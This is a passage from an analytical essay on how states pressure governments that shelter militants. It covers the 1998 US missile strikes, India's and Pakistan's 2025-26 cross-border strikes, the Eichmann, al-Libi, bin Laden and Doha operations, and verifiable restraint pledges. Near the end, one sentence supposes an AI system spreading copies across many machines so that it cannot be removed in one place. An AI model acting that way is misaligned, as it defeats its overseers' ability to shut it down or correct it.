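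The missiles had to cross Pakistan, which had tested nuclear weapons that May and might have mistaken them for an Indian attack. Washington therefore sent General Joseph Ralston, its second-ranking military officer, to Islamabad to reassure Pakistan's army chief. Pakistan's air defences did not detect the missiles. Officials in Washington later speculated that someone in Pakistan had warned the Taliban or bin Laden. The Commission reports no proof of this, but warning another country to prevent an accidental war can also alert the target.

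On the day of the strikes, the United States reported them to the Security Council as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 20 August 1998 from the Permanent Representative* (1998) refers to "a series of armed attacks" on American embassies and citizens, and to "convincing information" that bin Laden's organisation had bombed the embassies. In a letter to Congress published by the White House (1998), Clinton also called the strikes "a necessary and proportionate response" to an imminent threat of further attacks. He needed this second argument because self-defence does not cover revenge for a past attack.

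Britain and France supported the strikes, Inter Press Service reported. The Security Council discussed them in private on August 24 and took no action. That day the Arab League condemned the attack on Sudan but did not mention Afghanistan, according to a chronology by the Institute for Palestine Studies (1998). The Taliban had few allies, and the case against the camps was much stronger than the case against the factory.

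### The al-Shifa factory

American officials feared that the al-Shifa factory was making an ingredient of the nerve gas VX with bin Laden's money. Their main physical evidence was a soil sample. According to the Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian group that opposed the strike, a CIA operative collected the sample in December 1997 across the street from the factory, about 60 feet from the entrance and on someone else's land, and the agency did not test it until July 1998. The test found EMPTA, a chemical that can be used to make VX. Critics later argued that the laboratory could have mistaken a similar chemical, found in some pesticides, for EMPTA.

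Senior State Department officials thought they had independent confirmation of what the White House counterterrorism staff believed about the plant, but the 9/11 Commission found that both groups were probably relying on the same report. Mary McCarthy, who oversaw intelligence programmes at the National Security Council, warned at first that the government needed "much better intelligence on this facility" and that its link to bin Laden was "rather uncertain".

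Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, told the Commission that he had imagined sparing the factory and then seeing nerve gas released in the New York subway two weeks later. His fear had some basis, since a Japanese cult had released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. But the same reasoning would justify bombing almost any suspicious building, because the imagined attack would be worse than the loss of one building.

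The Americans were also wrong about who owned the factory. Salah Idris, a Saudi businessman born in Sudan, had bought it about five months before the strike, apparently without the Americans knowing. After the strike, the US Treasury froze his money in American banks. He sued, and in May 1999 the Treasury released the money without having presented any evidence against him.

Sudan let journalists inspect the ruins, and the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 23 August 1998 from the Permanent Representative* (1998) came with four documents disputing the American claims. Berger said right after the strike that the plant was "producing chemical weapons", but he later told PBS Frontline only that it was "associated with chemical weapons". He never stopped defending the decision to strike, and wrote in an October 1998 article, later excerpted by The Washington Times (2005), that leaving the plant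 alone would have been "the height of irresponsibility".

The New York Review of Books reported that Jamal al-Fadl, a former al-Qaeda member, testified at the trial of the embassy bombers in 2001 about chemical weapons work in Hilat Koko, a part of Khartoum where Sudan's security service has a large compound. The Americans may therefore have suspected a real programme and bombed the wrong building. Clinton, Tenet and Berger told the Commission that they had judged correctly, but it found that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

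The missiles killed one person at the al-Shifa factory and injured ten. The factory had made more than half of Sudan's medicines, according to doc.surf's *Operation Infinite Reach*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, and the number of people who died for lack of them is in dispute. Werner Daum, Germany's ambassador to Sudan at the time, guessed in 2001 that it was several tens of thousands. Nobody has done a survey that could support such a figure. Researchers would have had to separate these deaths from those caused by civil war and famine, and to allow for the drugs that Sudan imported instead. It would still be surprising if the loss of the factory's medicines had caused no deaths.

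In *Save in the Common Interest* (2025), the legal scholar Carsten Stahn proposes clearer standards of evidence for strikes in self-defence, and compensation when a strike turns out to have been unnecessary or disproportionate. Both proposals would fit this case, in which Idris sued for compensation in American courts and lost.

### Omar's telephone call and the Saudi talks

On August 21 Mullah Omar publicly vowed to protect bin Laden "with our blood at all costs". The next day he telephoned Michael Malinowski, the State Department official responsible for Afghanistan and Pakistan. This is the only time he is known to have spoken directly to an American official. According to a cable summarised in *The Taliban File Part IV* (Elias 2004), Omar asked for evidence against bin Laden, advised that Clinton resign to restore America's popularity among Muslims, and predicted that the strikes would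 unite Islamic fundamentalists and cause more terrorism. Malinowski nevertheless found him "in no way threatening", and Omar said he was open to a dialogue about bin Laden.

For a few weeks the strikes seemed to have some effect. Hamid Karzai, who later became Afghanistan's president, told American diplomats that several Taliban officials were very unhappy with Omar for turning the United States against their country. Taliban delegates asked Ambassador Milam what would happen to bin Laden if they sent him to Saudi Arabia.

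Saudi Arabia had already been trying to get the Taliban to expel bin Laden. Prince Turki bin Faisal, the head of Saudi intelligence, had met Omar that summer and obtained his promise to do so, apparently through a mixture of incentives and threats. In September Turki asked Omar whether he would keep the promise, and Omar said no. Both sides shouted, and Omar denounced the Saudi government, whose decision to allow American troops in the kingdom he considered illegitimate. Saudi Arabia, one of only three countries that recognised the Taliban government, then suspended diplomatic relations with it. In November Omar's aide Muttawakil told the Americans that the Taliban had offered a workable way to expel bin Laden and that only Saudi "pride" had stood in the way.

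### Did the strikes bring the Taliban and al-Qaeda closer?

The National Security Archive argues that the strikes may have brought the Taliban and bin Laden closer together. After them, two Taliban clerics issued a religious ruling requiring Muslims to protect bin Laden. Muttawakil said that the leadership in Kandahar would have fired missiles at Washington if it could have. In October the US embassy in Pakistan reported that Omar and bin Laden often ate together, and wondered whether Omar was taking up bin Laden's cause as his own. The embassy admitted that this was speculative.

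On the other hand, Omar had made his promise to Turki before the strikes and had not yet acted on it when they came. The 9/11 Commission found that none of the later pressure, including two rounds of UN sanctions, had any visible effect on him. He had at least one subordinate executed for opposing his policy on bin Laden. He was so committed to that policy that he might well have broken his promise even without the strikes.

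Taliban officials could also resent the missiles without liking bin Laden, their target. Muttawakil suggested in November 1998 that the United States could solve the problem by killing bin Laden, though he then asked it not to. Dawn reported that in 2001 another Taliban representative, Noorullah Zandran, told the Americans that "we wished your missiles had hit him". A strike that killed bin Laden might have caused less trouble with the Taliban than one that missed.

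Between Omar's promise and his refusal, al-Qaeda bombed two embassies, and the United States began demanding bin Laden for trial and fired missiles at Afghanistan. Nobody can cleanly separate their effects. The strikes probably made it harder for Omar to yield that autumn, but there is little sign that he was about to.

### India's strikes on Pakistan in May 2025

India has used force across the border after several attacks in Kashmir, including the 2016 Uri attack, which killed 19 soldiers, and the 2019 Pulwama bombing. After the Pahalgam attack of April 22, 2025, most observers expected it to do so again. *Four Days in May*, a reconstruction by the political scientist Christopher Clary for the Stimson Center (2025), notes that India released little evidence tying Pakistan to the attackers. Most governments still accepted India's conclusion because of Pakistan's long record of supporting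 such groups.

India started with a non-military penalty. On April 23 it suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the region's rivers between India and Pakistan, until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" gave up its support for cross-border terrorism. Pakistan denied supporting terrorism and could not have known what would satisfy this demand.

Early on May 7, fifteen days after the attack, India hit nine sites in about 25 minutes, five in Pakistani-controlled Kashmir and four in Pakistan's Punjab province. These were India's first strikes across the settled part of the border since 1971, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The most sensitive targets were in the Punjabi cities of Muridke and Bahawalpur, which had decades-old links to Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed. India avoided Pakistani military sites and called its action "focused, measured, and non-escalatory".

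India said it had killed more than 100 terrorists, while Pakistan said the strikes had killed 40 civilians, 15 of them children. Clary doubts that many militants were present, because Pakistan had two weeks' warning and had been clearing people from likely targets. He treats the strikes mainly as a signal that no part of Pakistan was a safe haven any longer. By that standard India succeeded on the first night, but the strikes did little direct damage to the militant groups.

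India may also have lost aircraft because of its restraint. It had not attacked Pakistan's air defences, to avoid killing soldiers, and within hours Pakistan appears to have shot down several Indian jets, with evidence for as many as four. Pakistan's leaders could have claimed victory and stopped there, but they sent drones into India that night and the next. India responded by attacking Pakistani radars. Because Pakistan publicly denied the first drone raid, many Pakistanis saw India's response as a new attack.

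On the night of May 9 India struck at least 11 military sites, including an air base near Islamabad, and Pakistan fired ballistic missiles. Even before that night, American officials had begun to fear a much larger war between the two nuclear powers. The United States pressed both governments to stop, and they agreed to a ceasefire on May 10. Fewer than 200 people had died, more than 50 of them from firing along the line that divides Kashmir.

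Air Power Asia's *IAF Set the New Narrative, Hitting Major Military Targets Deep Across Pakistan* (2026), which strongly favours the Indian side, reports that the ceasefire had largely held into mid-2026. The strikes did not lead Pakistan to dismantle Lashkar or Jaish. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) assessment quotes General Anil Chauhan, India's top military officer, as saying in August 2025 that governments were more willing to use force because "political objectives today can be achieved by short duration conflicts". This is true if the objective was to show that India could strike Punjab, but much less convincing if it was to restrain the groups.

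India has also threatened to answer future attacks the same way. Open's *Seventy Two Hours That Changed South Asia*, an approving Indian commentary, describes a policy under which any act of terror would bring strikes on targets chosen in advance. Such a policy might frighten Pakistan into restraining the groups it backs, but it lets any small group start a war. India did not apply the policy after the Red Fort bombing of November 2025.

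### Pakistan's strikes in Afghanistan since October 2025

Five months after the Indian strikes, Pakistan was making a similar case against Afghanistan. The Pakistani Taliban, or TTP, are an insurgent movement separate from the Afghan Taliban but long allied with them. Pakistan says the TTP attack it from Afghan territory. The Taliban government denies sheltering the TTP, much as Pakistan used to deny sheltering the Afghan Taliban.

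On October 9, 2025, explosions hit Kabul, a day or two after militants killed 11 Pakistani soldiers near the border. The Taliban blamed Pakistani aircraft and attacked Pakistani border posts two nights later. Pakistan said it lost 23 soldiers in the fighting. Qatar and Turkey brokered a ceasefire on October 19, but it did not last, and more clashes early in 2026 caused significant casualties on both sides. The Pioneer's *Pakistan confirms Air Strikes on alleged TTP hideouts in Afghanistan* (2026) described the fighting that June as the third major confrontation since October.

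Pakistan resumed its strikes in September after about three months of relative calm. Casualty figures from both governments appear in reports by The Pioneer, The New Indian Express' *Pakistan says airstrikes target militant hideouts in Afghanistan, killing 28* (2026) and Al-Monitor's *Pakistani airstrikes kill nine in Afghanistan, Taliban say* (2026). RFE/RL's *Pakistan Targets Afghan Border Regions With Another Round Of Air Strikes* gives Pakistan's reason for the October strikes.

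| Pakistani strikes in 2026 | Reason Pakistan gave | Deaths, according to Pakistan | Deaths, according to the Taliban |
|---|---|---|---|
| June: Kunar, Khost and Paktika | Attacks on security posts near the border | 26 militants | 13 civilians, 11 of them children |
| September 21: eastern Afghanistan | Two deadly attacks on its forces in the preceding days | 28 militants | 3 people |
| October 1: Kunar and Helmand | "Credible evidence" of militant activity | 22 "terrorists" | 9 people, including women and children |

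Pakistan presented these as strikes on the TTP's capacity. In June it listed a training centre, an ammunition store, a hideout and a command post among the places it had destroyed. If the strikes reduced that capacity, attacks inside Pakistan should have become rarer or weaker, but there is little sign that they did. New attacks preceded the September strikes, and in mid-November Pakistan reported killing 24 militants in operations on its own soil (Rahmati, 2026, *Pakistan Kills 24 Militants, Including Two Afghans, in Operations*). There might have been even more attacks without the strikes, but Pakistan has published nothing that would show this.

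The strikes have done no better at changing the Taliban's policy. Sputnik Afghanistan (2026), a Russian state outlet, reported that by late August 2026 the two governments had held several rounds of talks in four countries, mediated by Qatar, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and China, without a tangible result. Khaama Press' *Taliban Says Pakistan Rejects Dialogue* (2026) reported on October 31 that messages were still passing through mediators, though the Taliban accused Pakistan of refusing to talk.

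The Taliban have reasons to hold out. They fought alongside some of these men for years, and acting against them now would look like taking orders from Islamabad. Some Pakistanis also doubt the policy. Ariana News' *Former Pakistani envoy urges Islamabad to pursue dialogue with Afghanistan* (2026) reports that the former diplomat Mansoor Ahmad Khan argued in November that engagement and joint security work could deal with the TTP. Ariana News' *Pakistan calls for counterterrorism working group as Qatar reaffirms support* (2026) reports that Pakistan called for such a group on December 6, at the Doha talks on Afghanistan. A working group could at least settle which camps and commanders Pakistan wants the Taliban to act against, and how to check whether they have.

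### Signs that a strike has failed

A strike has probably failed if the sheltered actor moves out of reach, the host's public rallies behind its government, the host retaliates, or the coercing state stops pressing its demand. Some of these signs are stronger evidence of failure than others.

Intelligence agencies usually notice the actor's movements first. After August 1998, many of bin Laden's followers left Khost for Kabul. Bin Laden began changing where he slept, often and without warning, and took on more bodyguards. Afghans working for the CIA could still often report where he was, but the United States never again expected to find so many of al-Qaeda's leaders in one place.

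When strikes rally the public behind the host government, it becomes harder for that government to make concessions. This effect was weaker in Afghanistan in 1998 than in Pakistan in 2025. Several sources told American diplomats that many Afghans considered bin Laden "more of a burden than a blessing". Pakistan's government promoted the army chief, Asim Munir, to field marshal ten days after the 2025 ceasefire, although India accuses his army of protecting the groups that India had bombed.

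Retaliation by the host government is a more ambiguous sign, because a government may need to hit back before it can stop fighting. The Stimson Center paper suggests that Pakistan accepted the 2025 ceasefire partly because it felt it had hit back. Retaliation by the sheltered group is a worse sign. Sandia National Laboratories' *Osama Bin Laden*, a 1999 study for the US government, concluded that the American missile strikes had provoked a new round of bomb plots. It also concluded that they had drawn attention to the Taliban's ties to bin Laden and given other countries a reason to cooperate, if only to keep Washington from acting alone.

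In 1998 the United States kept its demand but let the threat behind it lapse. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, wanted to keep bombing al-Qaeda's camps whenever a target appeared. He argued that this might persuade the Taliban to hand over bin Laden and would show that the August strikes had not been a one-off. Defense Secretary William Cohen and General Hugh Shelton, the top US military officer, thought the camps too primitive to be worth expensive missiles, and Shelton called them "jungle gym" camps. Clinton and Berger worried that another miss would raise bin Laden's standing and bring him recruits. These were sensible objections to bombing empty camps, but the administration found no other targets it was willing to hit and did not strike Afghanistan again.

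## Seizing or killing the sheltered person without consent

In August 1998 the United States fired missiles at a place where bin Laden was supposed to be, but missed him. A government with better information can capture or kill the sheltered person itself, without the host's consent. Schelling would call this brute force. It needs no demand, deadline or promise of relief, because the host doesn't have to do anything.

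Governments rarely try to seize or kill a sheltered person without the host's consent unless they know where the target is and suspect that the host, or someone inside its government, would warn him. They must also be able to tolerate the host's anger, since the operation seldom stays secret for long. The table compares two captures and two attempts to kill.

| | Adolf Eichmann, Argentina, 1960 | Abu Anas al-Libi, Libya, 2013 | Osama bin Laden, Pakistan, 2011 | Hamas leaders, Qatar, 2025 |
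|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of location | Agents had watched his house | He lived at home in Tripoli | Circumstantial evidence only | Everyone in the peace talks knew the building |
| Warning to the host | None | Disputed | None | None from Israel |
| Force used | A few agents; no deaths | Army commandos; no deaths | Helicopter raid; five deaths | Air strike; six deaths |
| Host's response | Demanded his return, then settled | Called it a kidnapping | Protested and cut military cooperation | Condemned it but kept mediating |
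| International reaction | Security Council asked Israel to make reparation | A UN envoy criticised it | Security Council welcomed the news | Security Council condemned it |
| Result | Israel tried and hanged him | He died before his trial | US forces killed him | The leaders survived |

### Eichmann and Argentina's complaint

Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, was living in Buenos Aires under a false name. On May 11, 1960, Israeli agents seized him near his house. Nine days later they flew him out on an airliner that had brought an Israeli delegation to Argentina's national celebrations.

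Israel did not ask Argentina to extradite Adolf Eichmann before seizing him. Many former Nazis had settled there, and a formal request could have given him time to disappear. West Germany was then formally seeking the extradition of Josef Mengele, the Auschwitz doctor, who left Argentina before it approved the request.

Argentina demanded Eichmann's return and went to the Security Council when Israel refused. The other Latin American governments agreed the complaint was valid, according to The Southern Israelite's *Security Council to Decide On Argentine-Israel Problem* (1960). The UN Security Council's *Question Relating to the Case of Adolf Eichmann* (1960), known as Resolution 138, declared that acts like Eichmann's seizure could endanger international peace if repeated, and asked Israel to make "appropriate reparation". Eight members voted in favour, Poland and the Soviet Union abstained,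 and Argentina did not vote.

The Council did not ask Israel to send Eichmann back, and it noted the worldwide concern that he should face justice. Argentina expelled Israel's ambassador, but in August the two governments declared the matter closed. Israel faced only mild consequences because its agents had killed nobody and few governments wanted to defend Eichmann. The words "if repeated" in the Council's resolution suggest that it was tolerating an exception and did not want to set a precedent.

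### Al-Libi and the question of secret consent

On October 5, 2013, American commandos seized Abu Anas al-Libi in Tripoli as he came home from morning prayers. US prosecutors had indicted him in 2000 over the 1998 embassy bombings, according to DW's *Libya questions 'kidnapping'* (2013). The Americans took him to a Navy ship for interrogation, and the Pentagon said it was holding him lawfully "under the law of war", The Washington Times (2013) reported.

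Libya's government called the operation a kidnapping and said Libyans should stand trial at home (ABA Journal, *Libya says captured terror suspect should be tried in home country*). The UN's envoy, Tarek Mitri, said Libyans had every right to know what had happened and to demand respect for the law (Libya Herald, 2013).

American officials then told The New York Times that Libya had tacitly approved the operation, according to Equipo Nizkor's *U.S. says Libya gave tacit approval to suspect's capture* (2013). If they were right, Libya's protest was for show. A weak government may well prefer to consent in secret and object in public, but that works only if its partner keeps the consent secret. The day after the officials' remarks appeared, gunmen seized Libya's prime minister and held him for several hours. A militia linked to the abduction cited the government's supposed role in al-Libi's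 capture.

### Trial after an unlawful capture

Eichmann's lawyer argued that Israel could not try a man it had kidnapped. The judges answered that Israel had wronged Argentina, not Eichmann, and that Argentina had since settled its complaint. Under the rule lawyers call *male captus, bene detentus* ("wrongly captured, properly detained"), a court may try a defendant who was seized unlawfully.

American courts have followed the rule since 1886. The best-known modern case concerns Humberto Álvarez-Machaín, a Mexican doctor accused of helping to torture an American drug agent. In 1990 men working for the US drug agency abducted him from Guadalajara. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that the extradition treaty with Mexico did not forbid the abduction, so the trial could go ahead. The trial judge then acquitted him for lack of evidence.

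Courts elsewhere have been stricter. South Africa's highest court overturned a conviction in 1991 because South African agents had kidnapped the defendant from Swaziland. Two years later Britain's House of Lords ruled that judges could stop a trial if the authorities had deliberately bypassed extradition. They reasoned that a court should not benefit from its own government's lawbreaking. That seems right for ordinary crimes, since a court that accepts kidnapped defendants gives the police a reason to kidnap more.

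Judges have been more willing to try an abducted suspect when the charges are grave enough. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refused to release a man whom unknown people had abducted from Serbia, because it judged that the world's interest in trying him for crimes against humanity outweighed the intrusion into Serbia. A government planning a capture therefore needs to know which court will hear the case. Al-Libi pleaded not guilty in New York but died of liver disease in January 2015, days before his trial was due to start, so no court decided his guilt.

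### Abbottabad: from the courier to the compound

The CIA found bin Laden by following a courier. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official at the time, describes the search in CBS News' *Retired Admiral Bill McRaven and Michael Morell on the Raid*. In 2002 a prisoner in North Africa mentioned a man known as Abu Ahmed al-Kuwaiti. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, by then in American custody, told his interrogators that al-Kuwaiti had quit. He then returned to his cell, which the CIA had bugged, and warned the other prisoners to say nothing about the courier.

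The agency took several more years to learn al-Kuwaiti's real name and telephone number. It eventually followed him from Peshawar to a large compound in Abbottabad, near Pakistan's military academy, and told its director, Leon Panetta, about it in August 2010. The compound's walls were 12 to 18 feet high, and even the third-floor terrace had a wall blocking the view. The residents had no telephone or internet connection and burned their rubbish.

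President Obama heard about the compound in September. He ordered the CIA to find out who was inside and to tell nobody. Over the next two months the CIA learned that a third family lived there and never went out, and that the family's size and ages matched what analysts expected of bin Laden's family. It also confirmed that al-Kuwaiti still worked for al-Qaeda, which made it less likely that he was hiding a drug dealer. By late autumn the analysts were telling Obama there was a "high probability" that bin Laden was there, although nobody had seen him.

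### How sure the Americans were

Obama's advisers disagreed about how likely it was that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reports that the CIA team leader put the probability at up to 95 percent at a meeting in March 2011. Morell said 60 percent, most people were around 80, and some went as low as 30 or 40. Obama complained that the numbers disguised the uncertainty and concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty.

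Friedman and Zeckhauser think he could have used the numbers better. They imagine two urns, one with 40 percent red marbles and the other with 80 percent. Someone who picks an urn blindly and draws a marble has a 60 percent chance of getting a red one:

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6

A president who finds estimates of 40 and 80 percent equally plausible should act as if the chance were 60 percent. A wide range of estimates doesn't by itself make the chance 50 percent.

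They argue that analysts should separately report how much an estimate might change with more information. A president needs this to decide whether to wait. If another month of surveillance could move the estimate to 10 or 95 percent, waiting might be worth the risk of a leak. Panetta's account in TIME's *CIA Chief* includes a better argument for acting than any of the percentages. He says he told Obama that the compound's security was so tight that they probably already had the best intelligence they could get.

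### Why the United States sent a raid and told nobody

At the start of 2011, the CIA had about five plans for capturing or killing bin Laden. Panetta and his colleagues ruled out early the two that involved Pakistan. He told TIME that the Pakistanis "might alert the targets." Washington had suspected in 1998 that someone in Pakistan had warned bin Laden of the missile strikes, and this time he was living in a Pakistani garrison town.

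The other options were to bomb the compound or raid it. B-2 bombers or cruise missiles would have endangered the women and children inside and the neighbours. A smaller drone strike might have killed the man in the compound without establishing who he was, according to the 9/11 Memorial & Museum's *The President Considers*. In a raid, American forces could identify him and recover al-Qaeda's files, but they could also end up fighting Pakistani troops. Some of Panetta's aides remembered the failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980.

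Admiral William McRaven, who commanded the military's special operations raids, thought the attack itself was fairly routine. His forces were doing 10 to 12 such missions a night in Afghanistan. The unusual part was flying 162 miles into Pakistan undetected. When Obama asked him in late March whether it would work, McRaven said he didn't know and needed three weeks to rehearse.

Obama ran the raid as a covert action under the CIA so that the United States could deny it if bin Laden was not there and the troops got away undetected. On the night of May 1–2, one of the helicopters crashed inside the compound, which would have made denial hopeless. The troops killed bin Laden and four other people, collected his computers and papers, and left after about 40 minutes. The raid came almost nine months after the United States discovered the compound.

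Capture was possible in theory, but Panetta later wrote that the team would have taken bin Laden prisoner only if he "conspicuously surrendered", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US officials assumed that bin Laden would not be taken alive*.

Pakistan denied knowing about the raid beforehand (Inter Press Service, 2011), and its foreign ministry called it "unauthorised" and "unilateral", according to IOL's *US did not trust Pakistan*. Pakistan sent home most of the American military trainers in the country and imprisoned a doctor who had run a vaccination drive to help the CIA get DNA from the compound. Militants then used the story against polio vaccinators. The two governments kept cooperating because the United States still needed its supply routes and Pakistan wanted American money.

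### The strike on Doha

Hamas, the Palestinian group that attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, had kept a political office in Qatar's capital since 2012. Qatar says it hosted the office to support mediation that the United States and Israel had requested (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Qatar Strongly Condemns Statements by Netenyahu Regarding the Israeli Attack on Qatar*). On September 9, 2025, Israeli aircraft bombed a residential compound where Hamas officials had gathered to discuss an American ceasefire proposal.

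The intended targets of Israel's strike on Qatar included Khalil al-Hayya, Hamas's chief negotiator, and Khaled Mashal, who led Hamas abroad. Hamas said they had survived but that five lower-ranking members had been killed, including al-Hayya's son, according to What's In Blue's *Urgent Briefing on Israel's Strike on Qatar* (2025). The strike also killed a 22-year-old Qatari security officer. Within days Israel assessed that the strike had failed, Gannon writes in *Unwilling, Unable, and Unavoidable*.

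Finding the building had been easy. Qatar's prime minister pointed out that diplomats and journalists visited it. But Israel also had to know who would be in which room when the bombs landed, because an airstrike, unlike a raid, gives no chance to search nearby rooms for a missing target.

Qatar is an American ally and hosts a large US base, so the diplomatic damage was much worse than after Abbottabad. All 15 members of the Security Council, including the United States, condemned the strikes on the territory of "a key mediator" in a press statement (UN Security Council, 2025). On September 29 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu expressed regret to Qatar for violating its sovereignty and promised not to do it again, according to the *Readout of President Trump's Call with Prime Minister Netanyahu of Israel* (The American Presidency Project, 2025).

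The same day, President Trump signed an order promising to treat any armed attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States, so Israel's attempt to punish Qatar as a host ended up improving Qatar's security. CSIS's *Why Trump's Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* describes the order as a guarantee no Arab country had received before, though a later president could easily cancel it.

Mediation continued after the strike, and Al-Hayya led the Hamas delegation at the talks that produced a ceasefire in October. The strike may have hastened the deal by giving Washington and the Gulf states a reason to press Israel harder, though that was not Israel's aim in bombing Doha.

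### Two claims of self-defence

The United States based its legal case for the Abbottabad raid on its armed conflict with al-Qaeda and on self-defence. Officials referred to principles that the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, had set out in 2010. According to Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, these included the unwilling or unable doctrine. The doctrine was awkward to apply to Pakistan because Washington had never asked Pakistan to arrest the man in the compound. The United States answered that asking would have let him escape. That is plausible in this case, but any government could make the same claim about a host state it distrusts.

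Israel cited the bin Laden raid as a precedent at the UN Security Council's *9992nd meeting* (2025). The Israeli ambassador, Danny Danon, recalled that two weeks after the September 11 attacks of 2001, the Council had forbidden states to give terrorists safe haven. He said Qatar must expel Hamas and bring it to justice, "or Israel will". He also asked why nobody had objected to French strikes in Mali and its neighbours or British strikes in Iraq and Syria.

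Most of these comparisons are weak. France was fighting in Mali and neighbouring countries with their governments' consent, and Iraq had asked for help. Only the British strikes in Syria took place without the host's permission. The ban on safe havens doesn't authorise anyone to bomb a state that breaks it. Bin Laden was hiding, whereas Hamas's leaders were in Doha openly, for talks in which Israel was taking part.

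Israel's ultimatum to Qatar also came after the strike. In *Striking out*, Sharon (2025) quotes Yuval Shany, an Israeli professor of international law, as saying it was "not clear" that Israel had first given Qatar a choice between removing Hamas and facing a strike. Sharon adds that Netanyahu described the strike as a response to a shooting in Jerusalem the day before, which makes it sound more like retaliation than prevention.

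Israel's best argument is that its war with Hamas was ongoing and that these men helped direct it. Kutty (2025), in *Israel, Qatar, and the Limits of Self-Defense*, replies that this could at most make them lawful targets in the war. It could not justify attacking them in a neutral country, where Israel also had to show that force was necessary. That was very hard to show while American and Qatari mediators were working on a deal.

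### Wrong targets and angry allies

Agents sometimes kill the wrong man. In July 1973 an Israeli team in Lillehammer, Norway, shot Ahmed Bouchikhi, a Moroccan waiter, after mistaking him for Ali Hassan Salameh, a leader of the Palestinian group behind the killing of Israeli athletes at the Munich Olympics. Salameh lived until 1979. Norway, which was friendly to Israel, convicted five of the agents.

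A raid can also fail to capture its target. Israel National News reported that Navy SEALs attacked a seaside villa in Somalia on the same weekend as al-Libi's capture but left without the al-Shabaab leader they had come for.

A failed operation on an ally's territory can leave the attacker worse off. In 1997 Israeli agents poisoned the Hamas leader Mashal in Jordan, which had made peace with Israel three years earlier. Jordan caught two of them. To get them back and save the treaty, Israel had to supply the antidote and release Hamas's founder, Ahmed Yassin, from prison.

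### Groups that outlive their leaders

Even a successful killing may do little to weaken the group. Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) covers 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which a government captured or killed a militant group's leaders. Religious groups that lost leaders this way collapsed in 17 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent of religious groups that had not lost a leader. Jordan concludes that removing leaders is generally ineffective and can be counterproductive against large, old or religious groups.

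Bryan Price reached a more favourable result in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), a study of 207 groups between 1970 and 2008. Groups that lost a leader were significantly more likely to end. A group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end as one that kept its leader. The effect halved within a group's first ten years and may have disappeared after about twenty.

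The studies disagree partly because Jordan looked for collapse within two years, while Price followed groups for as long as they lasted. Neither can fully separate the effect of killing a leader from the circumstances that led to it. A government may reach a leader because informers have already weakened the group, or it may try hardest against the groups most likely to survive.

The findings on old groups agree, though. Al-Qaeda was about 23 years old when bin Laden died. It named Ayman al-Zawahiri as his successor within weeks, and it also survived after the United States killed Zawahiri in Kabul in 2022. Hamas was almost 38 when the Doha strike took place. Trump said later that month that "their leadership has been killed three times over," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), as he prepared to make a deal with their replacements.

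Seizing or killing someone without the host's consent therefore works best when the whole danger comes from one person in one place. An AI system with copies on many machines would not meet that condition. Of the four operations, only the capture of Eichmann fully met it, because by 1960 he commanded nobody and had no successor waiting.

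## Accepting and checking a promise of restraint

A government often settles for a host state's promise to restrain someone when it can neither persuade the host to hand him over nor seize him itself.

A pledge that outsiders can check has five parts:

- the names of the people or groups it covers;
- the acts the host will forbid, described precisely enough that observers would agree on whether one had happened;
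- access for observers to the relevant places and people;
- a date by which the host must report what it has done;
- a penalty that the other side can bring back quickly if the host cheats.

FATF's action plan for Pakistan came close to this standard, with specific items, deadlines, a site visit and the possibility of relisting. Three better-known pledges fell well short of it.

| | Sudan, 1996 | Pakistan, January 2002 | The Taliban, February 2020 |
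|---|---|---|---|
| Named actors | Bin Laden | Five militant groups | Al-Qaeda, but no individuals |
| Forbidden acts | None agreed | Terrorism from Pakistani soil, including over Kashmir | Threatening the United States and its allies; recruiting, training and fundraising |
| Access for observers | None | None | None in the public text |
| Reporting date | None | None | None in the public text |
| Penalty | UN and US sanctions, mostly over other matters | Indian troops on the border, until October 2002 | A halt to the US withdrawal, until August 2021 |
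| What followed | Bin Laden left for Afghanistan | Pakistan freed the groups' leaders within a year | Al-Qaeda's leader moved to Kabul |

### Sudan's offer to watch bin Laden

Bin Laden lived in Khartoum from 1991 as a guest of Sudan's Islamist government. By early 1996 the United States had listed Sudan as a state sponsor of terrorism, and the Security Council was demanding that it hand over three men suspected of trying to assassinate Egypt's president. Under this pressure, Sudanese officials began asking what they could do to improve relations.

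In March American officials gave Sudan a list of steps to take. Their main request about bin Laden was for information, such as the names and destinations of the fighters he had brought into Sudan. Elfatih Erwa, Sudan's minister of state for defence, later said he had offered to have the security services watch bin Laden for the Americans. Washington preferred expulsion, and bin Laden left in May. Erwa also claimed that Sudan had offered to hand bin Laden over to the United States, where he had not yet been indicted, but the 9/11 Commission found no credible evidence of this offer.

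Sudan's offer to watch bin Laden would have been very hard to check. The watchers would have worked for the government that had invited him, and the United States had withdrawn its embassy staff from Khartoum in February 1996. But bin Laden had a known address in the capital of a state that wanted relief from sanctions. If Washington had insisted on regular reports and sent its diplomats back, it might have kept better track of him there than it later did in Afghanistan. This is easier to see in hindsight, since American officials at the time regarded him mostly as a financier.

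### Pakistan's promise of January 2002

After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India moved about half a million troops to the Pakistani border. On January 12, 2002, President Musharraf announced on television that he was banning Lashkar-e-Taiba, Jaish-e-Mohammed and three other groups. He promised that Pakistan would not let anyone use its territory for terrorism, even in the name of Kashmir, but he refused to hand over any Pakistani to India.

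Police detained about 2,000 people and released many of them within months. Hafiz Saeed, Lashkar's founder, was free by the end of March, back in detention in May and free again in November. A court ended Masood Azhar's detention that December. Their organisations carried on under new names, and Pakistan banned some of the renamed groups in late 2003.

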